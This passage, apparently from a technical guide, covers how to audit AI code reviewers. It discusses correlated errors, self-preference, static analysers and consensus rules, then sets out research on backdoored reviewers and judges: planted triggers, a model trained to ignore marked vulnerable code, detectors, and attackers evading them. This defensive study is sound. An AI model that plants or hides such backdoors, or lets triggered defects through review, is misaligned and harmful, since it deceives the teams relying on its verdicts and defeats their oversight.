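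Low overlap between reviewers doesn't show that they are independent, because reviewers that each catch few problems will overlap little even if their errors are correlated. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, three models agreed on only 11 valid comments, and a single model found many of the others. Song's two models shared only 41% of the errors that either found, but that is more than the 25% expected if their errors were unrelated.

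Studies of code writing also find shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That improvement was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when the programs came from a single model.

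In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs written by AI agents on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in different languages. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting was very effective against one program's unusual failures, though it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

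Adding more models soon stops helping. If k reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. By this formula the nine are worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A reviewer from another developer is therefore the better choice, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Better models may not solve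 the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

### Estimating what neither reviewer found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two reviewers to estimate how many defects both missed. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and software engineers have adapted it to code inspection. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it needs counts of the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both.

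Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real defects, another finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. The first reviewer found 24 of the second one's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all defects, there are 40 / 0.8, or 50, in total. In general:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Together, the two reviewers found 46 different defects, so an estimated four remain. People have to confirm that the flagged defects are real, but nobody has to search the approved changes.

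The method assumes that the defects the second reviewer finds are no easier for the first to find than any others. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the code contained another 20 defects that neither model could recognise, the three counts would not change and the estimate would stay at 50, although the true total would be 70.

Song's planted errors show how far the formula can underestimate. It gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, when there were 150. It would put the number left after the two reviews at 17, but 65 remained. For the example team's 60 defects, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would together find about 53, and the estimate would also be 53. The team would conclude that almost nothing was left when about seven defects were still in the code.

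Positively correlated errors always lower the estimate, so a team can treat it as a rough minimum. Running both reviewers on the same planted defects is a better way to measure shared misses, because the team can directly count the defects that both miss.

### Whether models favour code they wrote

Models now write much of the code that they review. One concern is that a model may have the same blind spots in both roles, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs that a formal solver had proved vulnerable, and they recognised 70 as vulnerable. The models could therefore identify most of their own flaws, at least when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The test included no sound code, so it does not show how often they would have flagged such code by mistake.

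The other concern is own-model preference, where a model judges its own work more favourably than equally good work by another model. Early experiments measured this by counting how often models chose their own answers. But a model that wrote the better answer 80% of the time, and always chose the better answer, would have looked biased because it chose its own answer 80% of the time.

Later experiments used tests or independent judges to establish which answer was better, and counted only the cases in which a model chose its own answer when it was the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model will probably also judge answers badly on the questions it gets wrong, because it finds those questions hard. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it has no preference for itself.

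To measure how much a model prefers its own answers, one study replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of short Python problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own failing program an average probability of 37.8% of being better than a program that passed. With another model's failing program in its place, the figure was 6.5 percentage points lower, and only that difference can count as own-model preference. Across all tasks, comparisons of this kind explained about 90% of the preference that earlier methods had measured.

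The remaining 10% still matters for code. Seven of the eleven models tested on the Python problems still favoured their own failing programs by a statistically significant margin. The margin averaged about 4 points across all eleven models and was largest for Qwen2.5-72B, at 10 points.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) investigated what a model's preference for its own code depends on. Models chose the better of two short Python programs without knowing who had written them, and other models judged the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's in 63.4% and DeepSeek chose Claude's in 64.2%. The 11.8-point gap between Claude and Gemini was the only clear preference any model showed for its own code.

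Claude's preference for its own code disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, none of which affected whether the programs worked. Claude seems to have been responding to documentation. When only one program had a built-in description, Claude usually chose that one, even if other models had written both. A team could therefore remove comments before review as a remedy. But comments are ordinarily left in, so a reviewer that prefers its own style will still favour code it wrote.

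*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions of products, papers and films written by people and by the same five models. The reanalysis adjusted for how attractive each model's text was to all the models and for how often each model chose AI-written text in general. After these adjustments, the models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.14). The data would probably have revealed a preference of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

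All five models tested favoured AI-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%. If AI code reviewers have a similar bias, a second model won't expose it, because both will be too lenient with AI-written changes.

Other recent work still finds own-model preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models using pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores. After subtracting a baseline measured on comparisons that did not involve the judge's own answers, they found that stronger models were often no fairer. Having the judge compare several aspects of quality separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, two AI judges supplied the quality scores, so some "equal" pairs may have differed in ways those judges missed. *The Judge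 Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each model's ranking of a medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, and also found own-model preference, which persisted when the models' names were hidden.

The type of answer being judged helps reconcile these results. Style can be part of the quality of a medical or everyday answer, and no test can settle which answer is better, but tests can at least establish which program works. The preferences in the code experiments were also small or came from style. Most of the experiments forced a choice between two answers, so the effect is probably smaller when a model reviews a single pull request.

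A team can look for the effect in its own repository by having two reviewers judge the same changes. Suppose reviewer A approves 92% of the changes written by its own model and 85% of those written by reviewer B's model, while reviewer B approves 88% and 87% of the same two sets. Compared with B, A is 4 points more lenient on its own model's code and 2 points stricter on the other's. Differences in code quality can't explain this combined 6-point preference because both reviewers judged the same changes. Barkhordar and Thapa's results show that dividing the 6 points between A and B is harder, because the answer depends on the preferences of the third model used as the reference.

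### Static analysers

A static analyser searches code for known flaw patterns without running it. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep compares the code with patterns written in a similar form. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow data from one function to another. It can report, for example, that text typed by a user reaches a database command without passing through a function that makes the text safe.

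A static analyser gives the same result every time it runs on the same code with the same rules, regardless of the author's name or the pull request's description. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that it also needs few resources to run and can cover paths through the program that no test runs. Its errors have different causes from a language model's. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that AI detectors often misread complicated control flow and overlook code that already makes the data safe, whereas an analyser mainly fails when no rule fits.

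Static analysers' rules often don't fit real code. The short programs in Thornton's experiment with misleading comments contained only flaws that these tools can detect. But six C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in real programs, according to *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026). In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep with free rules found none of four known vulnerabilities in website plugins, while an AI approach found three.

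An analyser's totals can look right even when many of its individual results are wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people check 1,080 AI-written code samples and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep rated 60% as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human verdicts. CodeQL rated 80% as secure, so it must have passed nearly half of the vulnerable samples, if not more.

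Even a weak analyser can be a useful second opinion if it misses different defects from the AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer that catches 80% of defects, with an error correlation of 0.5, reduces the example team's missed defects from 12 to about 7. An analyser that catches only 40% would do the same if its misses were unrelated to the AI reviewer's. The misses may be partly related, since some defects are hard for any method to catch. The team would have to measure the correlation with planted defects.

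A general rule set probably won't catch a missing permission check, because there is no dangerous line to match and the analyser has no information about who should be allowed to do what. A team that knows about this weakness can write its own rule, such as one requiring every function that edits invoices to call the permission check. The rule can't verify that the function checks for the right permission. Developers or AI coding agents may also satisfy a rule with a superficial rewrite that leaves the flaw in place.

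### Requiring several agents to agree

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, with people still approving high-risk ones. Monperrus writes that human review is slow and that people tend to approve AI-written code without examining it closely if it looks correct. In response to the objection that an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect, Monperrus mainly proposes running several independent agents, perhaps with different models and prompts, and merging a change only when they agree.

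The benefit depends on how independent the agents are. The table assumes that each agent misses 20% of defects and flags 10% of sound changes, and that a single flag blocks a merge. In the correlated case, all the agents miss the same one in nine defects, as in the earlier example, and all flag the same one in 19 sound changes. The remaining errors are random.

| Agents that must all approve | Defects let through, unrelated errors | Defects let through, correlation 0.5 | Sound changes blocked, correlation 0.5 |
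|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% | 26.7% |

When the agents' errors are correlated, the second agent provides nearly all of the benefit. Going from three agents to five would block about 150 more sound changes a month in the example team and catch almost no additional defects.

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the same vulnerabilities it tends to write, and recommends specialised security models for the final approval. That might reduce the overlap, but in an experiment by Ron and colleagues, including Monperrus, programs written by different agents shared many failures.

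It also matters whether agents must agree to approve a change or to report a problem. Monperrus wants agreement before approval, so one agent's objection can stop a change. Copilot's Lite tier instead requires agreement before it publishes a comment. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested a similar rule that flagged code only if at least 60% of the models classified it as vulnerable. The rule produced fewer false flags but missed more vulnerabilities, including some that individual models had found.

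Monperrus's version offers real protection against tampering with a single model, because the other agents can still object. It offers much less if someone plants a false sentence in an instruction file that all the agents read. Monperrus also warns that text hidden in a pull request can manipulate a reviewing agent, and that no defence fully prevents this.

Even unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A team that merges on consensus still needs people to check a random sample of the unanimously approved changes.

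## Experiments with deliberately tampered models

A biased reviewer makes its mistakes in ordinary work, so a team can find them by collecting enough verdicts. A reviewer with a backdoor works normally until the input contains its trigger, the pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a backdoor by two rates. For a code reviewer, their definition becomes:

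P(approves | defective, trigger present) ≥ α

P(approves | defective, trigger absent) ≤ λ

where α is much larger than λ. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 20% of defects, so λ would be 20%, and α might be 95%. This is a skew between changes with the trigger and changes without it, but the team has no changes with the trigger to examine until the attacker submits one. Planted defects measure only λ. A paired test reveals the difference only if one of its two versions happens to contain the trigger, and a random audit will probably not draw the one or two changes that do.

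Researchers therefore study backdoors by planting their own in models. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how much a backdoor changes verdicts and how often a detector finds it.

### A judge with a favourite

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that score other models' answers. Their main evaluator was a version of Mistral-7B that rates answers from 1 to 5. The attacker also owned one of the competing models, which put the trigger into every answer. When the attacker altered 1% of the evaluator's training data and used a single token (a word or part of a word) as the trigger, the evaluator gave the attacker's model three times the score it deserved.

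The main experiments altered 10% of the training data, and the effect depended on how much the attacker controlled. An attacker who could only publish text online, hoping the evaluator's developer would collect it, raised the score by 20%. An attacker with full control of the data raised it from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The method also worked on a filter for toxic messages, which, like a code reviewer, decides whether something harmful gets through. With the backdoor active, the filter passed more than 80% of the toxic messages.

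A code reviewer is easier to exploit in one respect, because anyone who opens a pull request can type the trigger themselves. Tong and colleagues' attacker needed a second tampered model to write the trigger into answers.

As a remedy, Tong and colleagues tested model merging, which averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. They merged an evaluator that scores answers with one that picks the better of two answers. Both evaluators had backdoors, but merging them cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero, and the merged model still judged ordinary answers well.

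Merging can be done without knowing whether a model has a backdoor or what triggers it. But it requires the weights of two compatible models, which customers of a hosted reviewer don't have. The merged model is also a new reviewer, so the supplier has to measure its miss rate and false-flag rate again. Merging doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the original, so a supplier that suspects tampering should keep a copy to investigate. If it has also kept the training data, it may be able to find the source. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, traced bad code suggestions back to the training examples that caused them.

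### A code reviewer that ignores marked text

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft Azure trained models to ignore any text between two markers and tested this backdoor directly on code review. One example used a news article about a boy named Sam, with the name of his rare cancer placed between the markers. When asked what type of cancer Sam had, the untouched model named it. The backdoored model answered that the document mentioned a tumour but didn't specify the type.

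This failure is hard to notice in a reviewer because "nothing found" is also its normal answer to sound code. Someone who has read an article can see what a summary left out, but teams use an AI reviewer partly so that people don't have to read all the code.

To measure how completely the backdoored models ignored the marked text, Russinovich built a baseline that ignored it completely. He changed the software that runs the original models so that no information could pass from the marked text to the rest of the computation. He then replaced the marked text with other text of the same length and confirmed that every number the models computed outside the markers stayed identical, down to the last bit.

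The code-review test used 18 files, each with one real vulnerability between the markers. Russinovich also made a clean version of every file, with harmless working code in place of the vulnerable block. The results for Qwen3-Coder-80B, a coding model with 80 billion parameters (another word for weights), were:

| Marked vulnerable code | Untouched model | Backdoored model | Exactly blind model |
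|---|---|---|---|
| Review flags a vulnerability | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Explanation of the code mentions a vulnerability | 72% | 6% | 6% |
| Copy of the file includes the marked code | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model confirms that the marked content is present | 100% | 44% | 39% |

The backdoored model flagged 8 of the 18 vulnerable files, but the exactly blind model flagged just as many, so this count doesn't show that the backdoored model saw 8 of the flaws. A reviewer that can't read the marked block sees a function with its body missing. It may flag the code as incomplete, or guess the flaw from the function's visible first line, sometimes correctly. On clean code, the backdoored model behaved like the untouched one, which wrongly flagged 17% of the files.

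With only 18 files, the true rate behind the 44% could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. The drop itself is very unlikely to be due to chance. The untouched model flagged all 18 files, so all 10 differences went in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002.

The objections about incomplete code could help a team notice the problem. A developer who is told that a function has no body, but can see one, will probably dismiss the comment as an ordinary mistake. But a team that records dismissed comments could search them for complaints about missing code that was actually present.

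The backdoor also depended on the kind of text used in training. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned to ignore marked passages in news articles but still flagged 72% of the marked vulnerabilities in code, compared with 89% for the unmodified version. A version whose training included code flagged 39%. An auditor who tests only on ordinary prose could therefore miss a backdoor that works on code, and Russinovich recommends testing in several domains.

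### What each detector saw and missed

Russinovich tested a series of detectors on six models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. Some had simple backdoors, and all six had a stronger version designed to leave fewer traces.

Checking outputs without knowing the trigger did not reveal the backdoors. The backdoored models behaved normally on ordinary documents. Five of the six lost no more than 1.6 percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks, and several scores rose. Even when documents contained marked text, it was not detectable from the answers. GPT-4.1 compared 1,124 answers from each strongly backdoored model with those of its exactly blind counterpart and found traces of the hidden content about equally often in both.

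Gemma-3-4B tends to say yes when asked whether a document mentions something, whatever the document contains. When the thing asked about appeared only in the marked text, the backdoored model answered yes 30% of the time and the exactly blind version 35%. The backdoored model's yes answers are therefore not evidence that it could partly read the marked text.

Russinovich put facts between the trigger markers and asked the models about those facts. The untouched models answered 8 of 8 questions correctly, while the backdoored models answered 0 of 8 correctly. The test takes minutes and needs only ordinary access to the model, but the auditor has to know or guess the markers.

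Someone with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes layer by layer as it reads. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from the activations. Russinovich's probe had to identify which of 40 possible contents stood between the markers, so guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. On untouched models, the probe was right at least 99.9% of the time. On Gemma-3-4B with two simpler backdoors, it was right 57% and 79% of the time, so the activations still contained information about the text even though the models denied that the text existed.

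This probe failed on the stronger backdoors, as the table below shows. When Russinovich probed every layer instead of only the last, accuracy rose to between about 6% and 22% in the early layers of three models, perhaps because these layers detected the markers.

The last detector measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text while processing later ones. Russinovich divided the attention that later text paid to the marked passage by the attention it paid to an equally long passage just before it. A ratio of 1 means equal attention:

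| Model with the stronger backdoor | Probe accuracy (chance 2.5%) | Attention ratio, untouched | Attention ratio, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.7% | 1.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.6% | 1.59 | 0.00024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.2% | 1.60 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-32B | 2.8% | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-Coder-80B | 4.5% | 1.63 | 0.0002 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.7% | 1.69 | 0.43 |

In every model, attention to the marked passage fell to about a quarter of its normal level or less. But the probe also caught the simple backdoor in Gemma-4-31B, which attention alone would have missed because its ratio of 1.01 was within the range of the untouched models.

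Russinovich also tested attackers who took the detectors into account. None produced a working backdoor that escaped both the probe and the attention measurement, though he doesn't claim that this is impossible. The more immediate limitation is that both methods require the auditor to know the markers, and anyone who knows them can get a clear answer from eight test questions. The methods are more useful for screening a long list of suspected markers and for learning how a backdoor works.

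### Probes that don't need the trigger

Other probes look for signs of misbehaviour in general. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. It reports that probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes were trained only on generic contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

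A supplier could run such a probe on every review, and an attacker using the backdoor would provide the trigger. However, according to the same work, the signal may not appear in other model families or when attackers know about the probe. It may also be absent from a backdoor like Russinovich's, because a model that ignores a marked flaw and approves the rest of the code may be doing much the same computation as when it approves sound code.

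A probe can also test for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a particular Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the activations as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write in French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features linked to such triggers in the same family of models, and turning them off suppressed the language switch, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

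A team that runs a second reviewer model doesn't need to know what to probe for. When an attacker uses the backdoor, the pull request contains both the trigger and the flaw, and a model without the backdoor can still flag the flaw. In Russinovich's test, the untouched model flagged all 10 of the files that the backdoored one missed. The team would have to pick out such a case from the two models' ordinary disagreements, which numbered 184 a month in the earlier example.

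### Why an unknown trigger is hard to find

Auditors can identify a backdoor's markers if they have a list of candidates. Russinovich measured the attention ratio for 192 possible pairs of markers, and the true pair ranked first in every backdoored model he screened. In one model, the true pair scored 0.395 and the next most suspicious pair scored 1.43, with lower scores being more suspicious. A team that suspects particular comment tags or metadata fields could screen them this way.

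Russinovich tried searching without a list, changing the markers step by step and keeping whatever lowered the attention ratio. The search never reached the true pair because the ratio hardly changes until most of the trigger is in place. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The word "magnificent" pushes its verdict towards "positive", even though nobody planted this effect. In code review, the claims of safety that Alexopoulos and colleagues added to their prompts had a similar effect, so a search for phrases that turn flags into approvals would find them in a clean model too.

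Comparing a model with its untouched version helps distinguish a planted marker from an ordinary weakness. In Russinovich's screening, the true markers produced an abnormal ratio in the backdoored models and a normal one in the originals. A phrase that sways both versions equally is a weakness worth fixing, but it isn't evidence that someone tampered with that particular copy.

### Five ways to search

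BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, giving the model the first word tends to make it complete that sentence regardless of the rest of the prompt, whereas a clean model's continuations vary. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and measures how much probability the model gives to the same continuation across prompts. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. It can work without the weights, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test on three closed OpenAI models.

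Code causes problems for this approach, because honest programs are full of predictable sequences. After the word "month", for instance, a clean model may list the names of the months in prompt after prompt. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, found that BAIT raised false alarms on 19 of 27 clean code-writing models. Their own scanner, CodeScan, works as follows:

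1. The auditor chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete safely.
2. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each program and has the model continue.
3. It compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring names and constants.
4. If many of them share a structure, another AI model checks whether that code contains the chosen flaw.
5. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as tampered with. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

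How well the fourth step works depends on which model does the checking. GPT-4 recognised only 36% of vulnerable samples that had been disguised to fool static analysers, while GPT-5 mini, which CodeScan uses, recognised 95%. When the prompt named the flaw, as it does in CodeScan, GPT-5 mini recognised all of them.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. So their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for strings that recur. It then puts each string into a prompt and checks for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that triggers cause. The auditor doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. According to AI News, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write vulnerable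 code.

A trigger can even leave a trace in a model's weights that is detectable without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a narrower task, with their base models. If a model has learned to react to a particular word, the early layers that process this word should have changed unusually strongly. The method scores every token for this change and compares the scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. This second comparison is essential because even two unrelated clean models rank tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

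The remaining approach is to ask the model. Shen and colleagues instructed poisoned models to name their triggers, and the answers scored zero. The models had learned that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but could not infer the trigger from the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models further by having them propose triggers. A program attached each proposed trigger to ten test requests and rewarded the model according to how often the bad behaviour appeared. One model first suggested "fake weight loss drug", later "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally the correct answer, "SUDO".

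The five models' final answers scored between 0.54 and 1.00 for overlap with the true triggers, where 1 is an exact match. The lowest-scoring answer gave five repetitions of a character instead of ten, but five were enough to set off the backdoor. A filter that used the recovered triggers caught between 80% and 100% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Retraining the models to behave properly when the recovered triggers were present reduced the attacks' success rate from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less.

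### How the scanners compare

| Method | Tampered models found | False alarms on clean models | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT on code-writing models | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | Output probabilities and suitable prompts |
| CodeScan (Yan and colleagues) | 84 of 84, with the right flaw identified in 81 | 2 of 27 | Ordinary access and a list of suspected flaws |
| Memory-based scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The weights |
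| Reading weights (Khilar) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models |
| Self-report (Shen and colleagues) | 5 of 5 | Not tested | Ability to train the model, its training data and knowledge of the bad behaviour |

BAIT recovered the planted flaw within six hours in 8 models. It also flagged many others, but for the wrong code.

These scanners were tested on too few clean models to show how often they raise false alarms. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true rate as high as 21%. Even a modest rate matters if tampering is rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. If the scanner finds all 10 and has CodeScan's false-alarm rate of 7.4%, it will raise about 83 alarms, and only about one in eight will be correct.

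An alarm that comes with a suspected trigger is easy to check. The team can add the trigger to 30 planted defects and see whether the reviewer now approves the ones it caught before. If it does, and the untouched model doesn't, someone has very probably tampered with the reviewer.

None of the scanners in the table has been tested on code reviewers, and some would be hard to adapt. BAIT needs an output that stands out, but a tampered reviewer's output is an approval, which a healthy reviewer also gives most of the time. CodeScan examines the code a model writes, so it could reveal poisoning in a reviewer's underlying model if the poisoning also affected code-writing, but not a backdoor that works only during review. The memory-based scanner and the self-report method are more promising, because neither requires the attacker's output to be a fixed text. For self-report, the team could define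 the bad behaviour as approving a planted defect.

Most of the successes also involved small models and fixed phrases. Khilar's 14 backdoors were in models with fewer than half a billion parameters, and he showed that attackers who know his method can hide from it without weakening the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights that his method reads were restored to their original values, so the trace can lead an auditor to the trigger but not to the part of the model that needs repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has been tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

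A trigger can also be a meaning instead of a phrase, such as any change that concerns refunds. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers from models' internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) got close to some triggers. For a model that misbehaves when a prompt starts with a special deployment tag, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but they would show an auditor where to look.

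A customer of a hosted reviewer can use very little of this. Three of the five methods in the table need the model's weights or the ability to train it. A service like Copilot provides neither, so its customers depend on the supplier to run the scans.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can escape every practical test. They consider a classifier, a program that gives one of two verdicts on an input. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. The attacker has a secret key and can use it to turn any input into a slightly different one on which h̃ gives the opposite verdict. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible time,

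|P(A accepts h) − P(A accepts h̃)|

is negligibly small, so that the test does no better than guessing. "Feasible" has a precise meaning here: the running time may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. How strong the guarantee is depends on what the test may examine.

If the auditor can only submit inputs and see verdicts, the theorem applies to any classifier. Even someone who can query both the original and the tampered version can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as much of internet security already does. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a team that caught one malicious pull request could not use it to find or block the next.

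If the auditor has the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The proofs also need stronger assumptions that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about finding hidden structure in random data have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

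The result for auditors without the weights applies in principle to AI code reviewers, since a reviewer that approves or flags a change is a classifier. The operator of the hosting service could add the signature check to the software around the language model. Customers who see only verdicts could not rule this out by testing, no matter how many planted defects they submitted. The theorem shows that such a reviewer could exist but is not evidence that any supplier has built one.

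The result for auditors who have the weights does not apply to the language models in use, which have many layers and learn nearly all of their weights from data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any trained network that is then put through obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. The proof assumes a very strong form of obfuscation, and developers don't normally release obfuscated models. The paper also outlines how similar ideas might apply to language models.

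*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves a theorem in the opposite direction for attackers who can influence a model only by adding poisoned examples to its training data. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that recognises the trigger from those examples. If training can learn the rule efficiently, so can a defender with access to the weights, using no more examples than the attacker did. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. A secret key therefore gives this attacker no advantage.

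This result would cover the attackers in BADJUDGE who only altered training data. It gives no assurance about a supplier or insider who controls the training process or writes to the weights directly. Russinovich's backdoors, for example, came from a specially designed training process. The result proves that an efficient reconstruction method exists, but it does not provide a scanner that works on a model with 80 billion parameters.

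Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to disable backdoors without finding them, for example by adding random noise to a classifier's input. The noise can destroy a trigger if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. A team could do something similar by reviewing each pull request twice, once as submitted and once without its comments and description, and sending it to a person if the verdicts differ. This would expose a backdoor like Russinovich's if the markers were comments, because removing them would make the code between them visible to the reviewer again. In the earlier example of paired tests, 5% of verdicts changed between two identical runs, so a team with 2,000 pull requests a month should expect to send at least 100 of them to a person by chance alone.

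## Detecting a change in the reviewer over time

The methods described so far measure an AI reviewer at one moment, and the supplier's next update can make their results outdated. As shown earlier, the share of ordinary pull requests that the reviewer flags barely changes when it misses more defects, and it also changes when developers submit different code. An anchor set, which is a fixed collection of changes with settled human verdicts (say, 200 old pull requests), avoids both problems. The reviewer judges the set again at intervals. Since the code and the right answers stay the same, a lasting shift in the error rate must come from the reviewer.

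In the examples below, the reviewer gets 10% of anchors wrong at the start, and the team has it judge 50 randomly chosen anchors each week.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots the number of errors each week against a limit that an unchanged reviewer would rarely reach. Here the expected number is 5 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, or 11.4, so the team raises the alarm at 12 or more errors. An unchanged reviewer makes that many in about 0.3% of weeks, or one false alarm about every six years.

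The chart catches large, sudden changes quickly. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the first week has an 86% chance of reaching the limit of 12 errors. But the chart treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect smaller increases. If the rate rises to 15%, only 6% of weeks reach the limit, and the team could see eight or nine errors a week for months without an alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart carries the excess forward. Each week, the team adds the errors beyond an allowance, here 7, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

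new sum = max(0, old sum + errors − 7)

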